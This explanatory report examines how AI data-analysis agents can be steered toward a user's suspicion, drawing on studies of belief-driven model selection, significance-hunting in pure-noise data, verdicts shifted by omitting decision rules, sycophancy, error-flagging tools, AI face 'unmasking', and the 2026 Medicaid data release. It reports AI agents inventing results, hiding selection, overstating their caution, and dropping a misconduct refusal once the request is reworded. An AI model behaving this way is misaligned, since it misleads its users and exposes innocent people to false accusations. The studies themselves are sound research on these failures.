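The logs show two ways in which the beliefs affected the results. The first was by changing how the agents explored the data. The two groups got almost identical estimates in the first round, but their estimates diverged as each agent reacted to what it had found. For example, two agents saw nearly the same small negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The one with the pro-immigration prompt wrote that differences between countries probably distorted them, and adjusted for those differences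 in its next models. The adjustment was reasonable, but the other agent had seen no need for it because its estimates already supported the view in its prompt.

The other was selection. On all four questions, the model an agent finally reported was closer to its assigned belief than the average model from its last round.

Many of the choices were small and technical. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those based on new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration prompt based their analyses on new arrivals more often. Someone checking either kind of analysis would find a sensible measure of immigration and no obvious error.

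Reviewers passed most of the reports. An AI reviewer built on a different company's model found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the gaps above come only from those 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). Pass rates did not differ noticeably between opposing beliefs. Reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper, so they could not have known about the 99 models the agent had left out.

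These pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, partly because an AI agent had already checked the reports and repaired some of their statistics before the review. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%), but a reviewer that passed 86% of reports at random would agree about as often. The review therefore shows that most reports looked respectable, but gives little reason to think that the AI reviewer could identify the weak ones.

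Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone could commission 20 reports for about $34 and publish the one they liked best. Human researchers also pick favourable results. Miao and colleagues calculated an "m-value" for each human result, which measures how extreme it is among acceptable analyses of the same data. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% were in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Part of that difference may arise because results were compared against the agents' own analyses, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried.

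### Asking for a particular answer

A suspicious amateur may mention a belief to the AI, or may ask it to find evidence for that belief. Bertran and colleagues compared these two kinds of prompt in 4,946 runs with four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and two of the Chinese Qwen3 models. They used the data on football referees, data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, and a US election survey covering television news and political views. Each AI analyst received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose its own methods.

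Of the five prompts, one was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The fourth asked for an exhaustive search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth told the AI analyst to maximise the evidence by whatever means and to keep this instruction out of its report.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming trial. Most of the increase came from the requests to search for support. Changing the belief in the prompt from sceptical to enthusiastic made only a modest difference.

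An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and passed 3,303 (67%). It rejected runs for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. The table shows the share of runs it rejected under the neutral prompt and under the strongest request for support.

| Model | Rejected, neutral prompt | Rejected, strongest request for support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
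| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |
| All four | 23% | 57% |

The auditor caught many of the most aggressive analyses, which reduced but did not eliminate the difference in results between prompts. It was the same model as one of the four analysts, so it may have missed the same errors as that analyst. It also had the transcripts, while someone who reads an accusation online usually sees only the final claim.

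Even the neutral prompt produced many bad runs. In early trials, some AI analysts confidently reported made-up results. Others repeated the referee study's published findings, which were presumably in their training data, without analysing the data they were given. An AI analyst that had encountered a rumour about a clinic could conceivably present the rumour as a finding from the billing file.

### Right numbers, wrong verdict

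Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined an AI analyst's estimates separately from the conclusion it draws from them. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (running GPT 5.5). Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral prompt, 20 with a prompt stating an anti-immigration belief, and 20 with a prompt asking it to choose the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

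The request for matching results barely changed the estimates. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. For Codex, the share rose from 23.4% to 24.7%.

But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 with the request. Codex's count rose from 3 to 5, which could easily be chance. The stated belief alone had no clear effect on either agent. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 5 runs and Codex in 4.

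Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving out the rule for deciding. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans set a rule in advance, for example that at least four of six results must be negative and significant, and ten of its conclusions quoted such a rule. When the prompt asked for matching results, only two conclusions quoted one. Twelve of the 20 plans contained no rule at all, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Fewer runs openly loosened the standard, though one accepted a p-value of 0.10.

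This matters for false accusations because an accusation is a verdict. The invented clinic's billing had in fact quadrupled, and checking the AI analyst's arithmetic would have found no error. The mistake was to conclude from the increase that the clinic was stealing. If investigators write down beforehand what would count as evidence for and against fraud, that step is harder to take unnoticed.

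Claude Code did what the prompt asked, and the person who typed the request knew that the results were a selection. People who read the conclusion later would not know this unless someone told them.

### Searching data with nothing in it

Many amateurs have no particular suspect in mind and ask the AI to find something. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich tested a similar request in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), with much newer models. They simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. The rates for all four agents tested ranged from 54% to 98%.

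For comparison, someone who ran 15 independent tests on pure noise and reported the best would find a significant result about 54% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 tests. The agents did not necessarily run that many, since looking at the data before choosing a test can have the same effect.

Gunsilius and colleagues also measured how far an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They reran the agent on many random portions of a dataset, then divided how often it chose an analysis when the result looked favourable by how often it chose that analysis overall. A ratio of 1 means the result made no difference. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, the ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times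 as often when the result was significant as it did overall.

An agent's claim to have been cautious is therefore poor evidence that it was. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data. Gunsilius and colleagues use the reruns to calculate a better correction, which brings the rate of false findings in their simulations close to 5%.

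The prompt asked for a finding, so an agent that reported finding nothing would have been declining the task. This makes the results weaker evidence of dishonesty but more relevant to amateurs, who often ask in the same way. A request for the ten most suspicious clinics in a state will produce ten names even if every clinic there is honest.

### Invisible forking

An agent can run its whole search after a single request, but a person can also steer the search one message at a time. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, calls the result "invisible forking" and gives three reasons why AI makes it worse. First, a new version of an analysis takes seconds instead of hours, so people try more of them. Second, the AI does not remember earlier attempts (Ashton calls this amnesia) and does not warn the user that the current result is, for example, the ninth. Third, the conversation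 makes each new attempt feel like a refinement that brings the user closer to the truth, when it is another draw from the range of possible results.

Suppose the man first asks for clinics with unusually high payments per patient and finds only cancer centres. He excludes those and gets a list of dialysis units, so he searches by growth instead, then by growth among small clinics, and finds his suspect. Each step corrects an obvious flaw in the previous one, and he would sincerely deny having fished for a result. But if the first search had turned up the suspect, he would have stopped there and never looked for the flaw.

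Traditional analysts also try several versions, but they have to write code for each, and hiding the attempts takes some effort. Ashton argues that a chat with an AI leaves no auditable record unless the user deliberately makes one. The output also looks like expert work, with neat tables and confidence intervals. In Ashton's example, a state measures the effect of a new reading programme by comparing test scores before and after. If the state changed its reading test in the same year, the analysis may show a precise and statistically significant improvement that reflects only the new test. A change in Medicaid's payment rules could produce an equally convincing jump in a clinic's billing.

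Ashton offers an argument but no experiment. Miao and colleagues' study supports the point about speed, since its agents fitted models for less than two cents each. The point about memory is weaker, because those agents kept the full history of their earlier rounds and their results still drifted towards the assigned belief as that history grew. An AI search can also leave a visible record. Miao and colleagues could trace every abandoned model because they had set up the agents to log each one, which human researchers rarely do. Such a record is easy to keep, but a user who wants a striking result has little reason to publish it.

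### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments give different answers about how easily a user can steer an AI analyst, especially about the effect of merely stating a belief.

| Experiment | Models | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Divergent, often opposing, conclusions | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Modest | Large |
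| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 | No clear effect | Verdicts changed for Opus 4.7 only |

The choice of model alone doesn't explain the pattern. Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration test using Codex with GPT-5.4 and found a similar gap, but Alizadeh and colleagues found no clear effect of belief using Codex with GPT-5.5.

The amount of searching probably matters more. Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models, and beliefs had almost no effect in the first round. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Codex produced only about 18 estimates per run and Claude Code about 53. If this is right, a quick question that reveals the user's suspicion does little harm, but a long session of follow-ups does much more.

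The studies also made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which produces a wider gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt, as Alizadeh and colleagues did. Miao and colleagues also looked at the one result that each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which hides any selection among them. Averaging can't fully explain the difference in results, however, because the verdicts of Alizadeh and colleagues' agents also barely changed with the belief. With only 20 runs for each prompt, they could have missed a moderate effect.

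The wording of a request can matter as much as its purpose. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues had two coding agents reanalyse four political science datasets that contained little or no real effect. When the prompt openly asked them to find significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. When the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they complied and inflated the estimates. An amateur could use similar wording without meaning to manipulate anything, for example by asking for the most that a clinic could have stolen.

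No company's models were consistently safer in these experiments. Codex resisted the request that changed Claude Code's verdicts, but GPT-6.1 Sol found significant results in noise more often than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Gunsilius and colleagues cite research suggesting that findings about particular models soon go out of date. They designed their correction to work without assumptions about how an agent searches.

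### Sycophancy and base-rate neglect

Here, sycophancy means that an AI agrees with the user's suspicion when the evidence doesn't support it. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers use the word for quite different things, including agreeing with false claims, praising users too much and withholding criticism. An AI that rarely does one of these may still often do another.

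The rate also depends on the subject. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Personal guidance is very different from billing data, but the figures show that the rate on some topics can be much higher than the overall average.

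Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of invented study results and asked it to explain them, collecting 480 reports. The summaries were of four kinds: a real effect, a solid finding of no effect, a study too small to tell, and an apparent effect explained by a confounder (another factor that imitates an effect). They also used four kinds of prompt, each for 120 reports. The model drew a wrong conclusion from the data in 1 report with a neutral prompt, 4 when asked for complete honesty, 31 when asked to build the strongest positive case, and 52 when asked for brutal criticism.

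Only 5 of the 480 reports made results look better than they were, so the errors weren't simple flattery. When users asked for a positive reading of the study that was too small to show whether there was an effect, all 30 reports were wrong, mostly because they declared too confidently that there was none. Requests for brutal criticism did more damage, and 29 of 30 reports on the real effect cast doubt on it. An investigator who asks an AI to tear apart a clinic's explanation may therefore get objections to a good explanation. Someone defending a dishonest clinic could use the same kind of request to get objections to sound evidence of fraud.

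None of the 120 reports on the confounded data reached a wrong conclusion, whatever the prompt. However, the summaries stated that the effect had failed a check for the confounder, so the model only had to pass on the warning. The result is therefore only partly encouraging for cases like the clinic's, where the takeover was a confounder. The man's ranking of clinics by growth came with no such warning, so someone would have had to look for the takeover first.

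The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable because another language model judged the reports. One of its labels was for reports with a wrong conclusion, and another was for reports in which only the tone had changed. These labels are incompatible by definition, but the judge gave both to nearly all the critical reports on the real effect.

None of these experiments measured base-rate neglect, a separate mistake in which someone judges how likely guilt is without considering how rare wrongdoing is. The simplest test would give a model the base rate and error rates from the hypothetical Medicaid example and check whether its answer is 15%. A harder and more realistic test would give it only a list of flagged clinics and check whether its response brings up how common fraud is before the user does.

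### From averages to a named clinic

In all the experiments, AI analysts answered questions about effects or averages in groups, such as the effect of immigration on attitudes across many countries. They never had to judge whether a named person or business had committed fraud, so none of the experiments' percentages is a rate of false accusations.

This difference could make an AI analyst either easier or harder to steer. Questions about averages often have no single correct analysis. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses on immigration, of which 71% gave a negative estimate and most of the rest a positive one. A reasonable person could defend many from either side. Whether a clinic billed for treatment it never gave is a simpler question, and an investigator can usually answer it by checking the clinic's records and asking its patients. An AI analyst with access to that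 evidence might be much harder to steer.

But amateurs seldom have that evidence. They have billing totals, which can look the same after a fraud or a takeover, and they can choose among methods and among hundreds of thousands of providers. An AI company may also have trained its models to be more careful about accusing real people than about estimating the effects of coffee, and these experiments could not have detected that. A direct test would put known frauds and unusual cases known to be innocent into a realistic billing file, vary how suspicious the user sounds, and count how many honest clinics the AI analyst names as suspects.

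## Tests of AI at spotting errors, misconduct and faces

Researchers have measured how often a program is right when it flags a result in a paper as wrong or a face as a match, because someone can look up the right answer. For published papers, the share of correct flags ranged from about 6% to 83%, and much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as correct.

### Statcheck

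The best-documented case is Statcheck, a program much simpler than today's AI that looks for misreported statistics. Psychologists at Tilburg University in the Netherlands helped to develop it. Nuijten (2018), one of the developers, explains in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* that the program converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value from the other numbers and flags any mismatch. For example, a paper might report t(58) = 1.91 and a p-value below 0.05, when the correct value is 0.06. Nuijten found at least one mismatch in roughly half of psychology papers. Most were small and probably copying mistakes, but in one paper in eight they may have affected a conclusion.

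In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 papers and began posting the results on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published work, often anonymously. According to Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer*, he posted an entry even when the program found no errors, and the authors got an email. PubPeer was best known for exposing faked data, and Schmidt (2016) objected in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that authors couldn't tell whether they were getting a friendly reminder or an accusation of misconduct.

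Statcheck had flagged 35 results in two of Schmidt's papers. Schmidt checked them and found 5 real mistakes and 30 false alarms, so only 14% of the flags were correct. Most of the false alarms came from a correction that psychologists often have to make when they measure the same people several times. They raise the p-value to correct for a violated assumption and, by convention, print it beside the uncorrected numbers. Statcheck recalculates from the uncorrected numbers, gets a smaller p-value and reports an inconsistency. It therefore flags authors who made the correction but not those who forgot it.

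Two papers by one annoyed author are a poor sample for judging statcheck's accuracy. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), by the program's developers, compared it with manual checks and put its accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. Schmidt used counts from the same study to reach a much less favorable conclusion.

| | Statcheck flagged it | Statcheck passed it |
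|---|---|---|
| Result really was inconsistent | 29 | 5 |
| Result was consistent | 19 | 632 |

Statcheck classified 661 of these 685 results correctly, or 96.5%. But a program that never flagged anything would have scored 95%, because nearly all the results were consistent. Only 29 of the 48 results that statcheck flagged were inconsistent, a precision of 60%. The developers reported a range of results for different settings, and these counts come from near the bottom of it. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop had told Retraction Watch that she would accept a check that was right 99% of the time but not one that was right 90%. Statcheck's accuracy here was closer to her higher figure, even though about two in five of its flags were false.

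The program also skipped 435 results that were not in the standard format. After including an estimate for those, Schmidt found that it caught only 52% of the inconsistencies. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, considers the missed results the program's worst fault, but also found a source of false alarms. When given 52 made-up results, each labelled with a different upper- or lower-case letter, the program misread 43 as chi-square tests, a common kind of statistical test.

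Statcheck's developers originally thought corrected p-values were too rare to matter. In a 2017 study, they found that such values were more common than they had thought but did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. Statcheck could therefore be roughly right about how often psychologists misreport statistics but wrong about a particular paper.

### Black Spatula and YesNoError

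Statcheck can check only one kind of claim, whereas a language model can read a whole paper. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort that uses language models to find errors in papers, is named after a study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen tools. A simple arithmetic mistake in the study led many people to throw out their spatulas.

heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which relays a report in Nature, gives the project's false alarm rate as around 10% after about 500 papers. It is unclear whether that means that 10% of the flags were false or that the tool flagged 10% of the sound papers. If it was the second, and the tool found half of the serious errors in a collection where one paper in ten had one, 64% of its flags would be false.

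YesNoError, a project with its own cryptocurrency, started publishing the issues it flagged in papers before people had checked most of them. Its *Eliminate errors in scientific papers* lists 3,544 potential issues in 1,333 of the 40,318 papers it had processed by early 2025, but gives no false positive rate. Of the flagged papers, 1,256 had a "writing" issue and 180 had a mathematical one. Examples on the site include inconsistent verb tenses and misspelt drug names.

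Some of these may not be the scientists' mistakes. One flag reports leftover typesetting code in a paper about diet drinks, and another reports a drug name with the letter O in place of a zero. Software that converts PDF files into text often introduces such faults. An amateur who reads such a flag needs to check the original paper before blaming its authors.

Checking the more serious flags takes an expert in the field. Steve Newman, founder of the Black Spatula Project, said finding such experts was its biggest bottleneck, according to heise online. Each analysis cost between 15 cents and a few dollars, so the project could produce flags far faster than anyone could review them. YesNoError planned to pay reviewers in cryptocurrency.

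### Papers with known errors

Researchers can score a model without asking an expert about every flag if they test it on papers with known errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, SPOT, from 83 papers containing 91 errors. They used only errors that the original authors had admitted and that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Each model received the full text and images and had to list every error and its location.

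OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models that Son and colleagues tested. It found 21.1% of the errors, but only 6.1% of its flags were correct, or about 15 wrong flags for every right one. Over four attempts, it found 62.6% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, which amateur investigators often look for. GPT-4.1, a much weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. The models rarely found the same error again in repeat tests.

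Son and colleagues scored the models strictly. They counted a flag as false if it didn't match an error on their list, and 76 of the 83 papers had only one listed error. A model that reported ten genuine flaws in one of those papers would have had a precision of at most 10% on it. Son and colleagues think unlisted genuine errors were very unlikely, based on case studies in which experts examined the models' answers. The choice of papers helped the models, though, because every paper in SPOT had a serious error. In an ordinary collection, where most papers have none, the same models would have produced even more false flags for each real error.

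SPOT's results are now mainly of historical interest, since o3 dates from April 2025. Later tests suggest that models have improved, but the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into papers, creating 713 test cases. When allowed to name ten candidates, the best model identified the inserted error 39.1% of the time, though most of its candidates could be wrong even then.

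*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a far better result from a checker built on GPT-5. Human experts examined 316 of its flags on published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the difference from SPOT is probably due to a better model, but the test was also easier. The experts confirmed a flag if it pointed to any real mistake, even one too small for a journal to correct, while a flag in SPOT had to match one particular serious error. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* adds that the 83.2% is the share of sampled flags that were confirmed, not the share of the 2,500 papers that contained errors.

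None of these three tests covers the models of late 2026. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes AI agents as adept at finding faults in decades-old papers, so 6% is no longer a fair estimate of a good checker's precision. Even at 83% precision, someone who published all 316 flags would have been wrong about 53 of them.

### Paper mills, invented references and AI-written text

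Most of the errors in these benchmarks could be honest mistakes. Other tools look for misconduct, including the work of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications. For a study in the BMJ, Adrian Barnett's team at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) trained the language model BERT to recognise wording that recurs in known paper-mill papers. QUT (2026) reports that the model identified suspicious papers correctly 91% of the time in tests on verified examples.

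That percentage alone doesn't give the precision, but the study's results over time help to estimate it. The share of papers that the model flagged started at around 1% and rose over two decades, so in the early years it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of honest papers. If that rate still held and the model detected 91% of paper-mill products, about 91% of its flags would be right with one paper in ten coming from a mill, but only about 48% with one in a hundred. The false positive rate may have risen since then, because scientific writing has changed and honest authors use stock phrases too.

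Barnett calls the tool a scientific spam filter. The comparison works for a journal editor, who can check a flagged paper before rejecting it, as people can check their spam folder. It works less well for an outsider who has a list of authors' names, because the only evidence against those authors is that their papers read like others that turned out to be fraudulent.

An invented reference is much better evidence, because anyone can check whether the cited paper exists. Such references are still uncommon but are increasing. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

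At that latest rate, if a checker caught every paper with an invented reference but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 73% of the papers it flagged would have no invented references. If the 1% applied to each reference instead, an honest paper with 40 references would have a one in three chance of at least one false flag. Meiklejohn's *Science at LLM Speed* describes a conference whose automated system wrongly flagged some real references, for example because translated titles looked suspicious. At least three people reviewed every case before the conference rejected a paper.

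AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, but an outsider has no comparable record to look up to check the estimate. GPTZero, which sells such a detector, also searched the published papers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for invented references. According to Fortune (2026), Tian of GPTZero said that around half of the papers with such references were probably AI-generated or had used AI heavily. Critics have often faulted AI-text detectors for false positives, but Tian argued that checking references is different because it tests verifiable facts. GPTZero says its reference checker is more than 99% accurate. An author wrongly accused of inventing a reference can produce the cited paper, but one wrongly accused of using AI may have no way to disprove it. Even a correct detection shows only that someone used AI, which is not misconduct where the publisher allows it.

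### Faces behind masks

Amateur investigators also use AI to "unmask" people in photographs. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people used the chatbot Grok to replace the mask with an invented lower face. The picture led others to misidentify the agent as the newspaper publisher Steve Grove. Cooper and Farid (2026) then tested whether such images can identify people.

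They used three sets of photographs. The first had one picture each of 400 people, evenly divided by gender and among four racial groups. The second had two pictures each of 100 people, taken in different places, lighting and poses. The third had two pictures each of 91 US senators, one in a face mask and one an official portrait.

For the first set, Cooper and Farid cut off each face at the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to complete it. They gave Grok only 80 of the 400 faces because it had no automated interface for editing images. For the senators, they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct the features under the mask. They then compared the results with the real faces using ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system that turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and scores the similarity of two lists from −1 to 1.

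| Pair of images | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Photographs of two different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |
| Original face and half-face completed by ChatGPT | 0.34 |
| Original face and half-face completed by Gemini | 0.52 |
| Original face and half-face completed by Grok | 0.51 |
| Senator's portrait and face unmasked by ChatGPT | 0.41 |
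| Senator's portrait and face unmasked by Gemini | 0.37 |

The unmasked faces resembled the right person much more than a stranger would, but much less than a second photograph of that person would. The scores for the completed half-faces may be too high, because each kept the pose and lighting of the photograph it came from. Cutting away half the face also removed more information than a mask would, because a mask can leave hints of the shape beneath. The images of senators avoid both problems, but senators are famous, so the models may have seen their faces in training.

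When an AI model reconstructs a masked face from a photograph, the resemblance to the real person comes from the part of the face that the camera recorded. The model fills in the rest with a mouth and jaw that typically go with such eyes, but many others would fit too, and the photograph contains little or no information about which are real. If a suspect's chin looks like the one in the generated image, the likelihood ratio of that match is close to 1, because the model would have drawn much the same chin whoever was behind the mask. A better model would draw a more convincing chin, but the photograph would still contain no more information about the real one.

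The results also changed from one run to the next. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the generated faces' similarity to the real one ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Gemini's scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. Someone who generates several faces can therefore keep the one that looks most like their suspect.

A face recognition system declares a match when two faces score above a set threshold for similarity. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches between strangers but misses more true ones. Cooper and Farid set five thresholds using pairs of different people, and measured how often an unmasked senator failed to match the senator's own portrait. The last column of the table below applies each threshold's false match rate to a search of 10 million strangers.

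| False match rate | Unmasked senators who failed to match their own portraits | Expected false matches among 10 million strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 10 |

With two ordinary photographs of the same person, the failure rate was below 0.005% even at the strictest threshold. AdaFace, a newer recognition system, gave similar results for the unmasked senators, with failure rates from 6.3% to 44.5%.

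Even a false match rate of one in a million can produce false matches in a large database, because the rate applies to each comparison and a face search makes one comparison for every face. A search of a million strangers would be expected to return one false match, with a 63% chance of at least one. A search of 10 million would return about ten. If the right person were also in that larger database, the system would find them only 48% of the time, so about 95% of all matches would be false. All matches would be false if the right person were not in the database.

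The real numbers could be worse. The 400 faces form only 79,800 pairs, far too few to observe a one-in-a-million event, so Cooper and Farid estimated the strictest thresholds by fitting a bell curve to the scores. They set the thresholds using real photographs and did not measure how often an unmasked face matches a stranger. If AI models tend to draw typical faces, their pictures may match strangers more often. A large database also contains siblings and other lookalikes.

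### What people do with a flag

All of these tests compare the AI's flags with the right answers, but none measures what users do after seeing a flag, and the harm depends heavily on that.

Some users check thoroughly before they act. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience journal retracts 13 papers at once* describes an editor who flagged 13 papers in late 2021, using a method that others have since questioned. Before retracting them, he spent more than a year examining the papers by hand and asked every author to answer a questionnaire. An outsider who published the initial list would have had only the disputed method to support it.

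A warning attached to a flag may not be enough. Each statcheck report ended with a note that the results were not definitive and needed manual inspection, and Hartgerink gave the same advice. But the reports went online before anyone had inspected them. The German Psychological Society argued in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that authors should first have a chance to check and comment, and that PubPeer should remove false positives immediately.

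Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* that anyone could comment on a report, including the paper's author. They also justified going public by saying that writing to authors privately about errors had not led to a single documented correction. That is a serious objection to keeping flags private, though it applies best to flags that someone has already verified. In May 2017, Schmidt wrote that even the demonstrably wrong reports were still uncorrected on PubPeer.

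## The 2026 release of Medicaid billing data

In February 2026 the US government published a file of Medicaid billing data, and officials encouraged the public to search it for fraud. The invented clinic case is modeled on this file. The release is the main real case so far of a government inviting amateurs to look for fraud in public data. Medicaid pays for the care of almost 80 million people on low incomes. The states run it under federal rules and share the cost with the federal government.

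A team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body Elon Musk once led, released the file on 13 February through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department. Until then, Davis explains, anyone who wanted Medicaid claims data faced a lengthy and expensive application. Guyer and colleagues add that even successful applicants could not see what managed care plans, the private insurers that handle most Medicaid spending, paid providers.

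Musk wrote on X that "the level of fraud is easy to identify" now that the data was public, according to Axios' *Musk declares victory with Medicaid data release*. DOGE claimed that the file would have made it possible to "easily detect" large-scale autism fraud in Minnesota, according to HFMA's *DOGE releases (then removes) Medicaid billing data to expand fraud oversight* (2026). DOGE's administrator, Amy Gleason, spoke of "having other people get involved". An HHS spokesman said only that the goal was to support program integrity. HHS's *Medicaid Provider Spending*, the description that accompanied the file, suggested using it for "outlier detection" but warned that data quality varied by state.

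The Treasury announced financial rewards for whistleblowers' tips on the same day, which gave people another reason to search the data. *Trump Administration Drops Medicaid Data to Crackdown on Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (Schieber, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Merrill Matthews, who supports the release but warned that large rewards could bring many claims of fraud "when there was none".

### Withdrawal and return

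By 27 February, HHS had taken the file offline, and a notice in its place said the data was "temporarily unavailable while we make improvements". By mid-March, a copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, was also gone.

HHS did not say what it needed to improve. The best clue is CMS's *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026), which officials filed on 2 April to announce that the file was available again. Officials had applied "disclosure avoidance techniques" to the file and concluded that it exposed neither patients' identities nor trade secrets, so the problem was probably patient privacy or the confidential prices that insurers negotiate. Nothing in the notice suggests that HHS was trying to protect providers from false accusations.

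By June, HHS's *Open Data Platform* (2026) listed the file again under a new name, with a date of 9 February and no earlier version for comparison. The returned file has 238 million rows, according to AINPI's *Federally excluded providers paid by Medicaid (HHS spending dataset)* (2026), an independent analysis. That is about 11 million more than in February, and the listing does not explain the difference. Someone who repeats a February analysis may therefore get a different answer without knowing why.

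The withdrawal did little to stop amateurs, because other people had already copied the file. HHS had identified providers only by number. On 5 March, while the official file was offline, the software company Gigasheet (2026) announced a searchable version and said it had added details such as names and addresses. Formula Bot's *Medicaid provider spending data* offers another copy with names and a tool that takes typed questions. A third group, IPAK, published what it called a permanent archive that anyone with a Google account could search "with typed prompts, not codes". It also urged users to take care that their results were not misleading.

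In July, CMS announced two more Medicaid files, one on prescription drugs and one on each provider's type and enrollment dates. The second could help amateurs avoid comparing a nurse's billing with a health department's. But Learn Laws' *CMS Unveils New Medicaid Data Assets to Enhance Transparency and Combat Fraud* (2026) reports CMS's warning that the amounts may include claims the state refused to pay. An amateur who missed this warning could accuse a provider of stealing money it never received.

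### What the file leaves out

Each row of the February file has seven fields. Four identify the billing provider, the provider who delivered the service, the billing code and the month. The other three give the number of patients, the number of claims and the total Medicaid paid. KFF lists the main omissions, and Milliman's *HHS's Medicaid provider spending data* (2026) adds that Medicaid pays only what a patient's other insurance does not. The table shows how each omission can produce a false flag, with an example. All the examples are invented except the one about personal care, which is help with daily activities such as bathing and eating.

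| Missing information | How an honest provider or programme can look suspicious |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses | A practice that treats severely disabled people bills far more per patient than its neighbours |
| Enrolment | A clinic's patient numbers surge because more people in its area have joined Medicaid |
| Payment rates | An agency's income rises by a third because the state raised its rates, though its staff work the same hours |
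| Place of service | A therapist who sees patients by video appears to treat more people than her small office could hold |
| Hospital stays and prescription drugs | Personal care appears to be Medicaid's largest expense |
| Other insurance | An agency whose patients have only Medicaid looks dearer than one whose patients also have Medicare |

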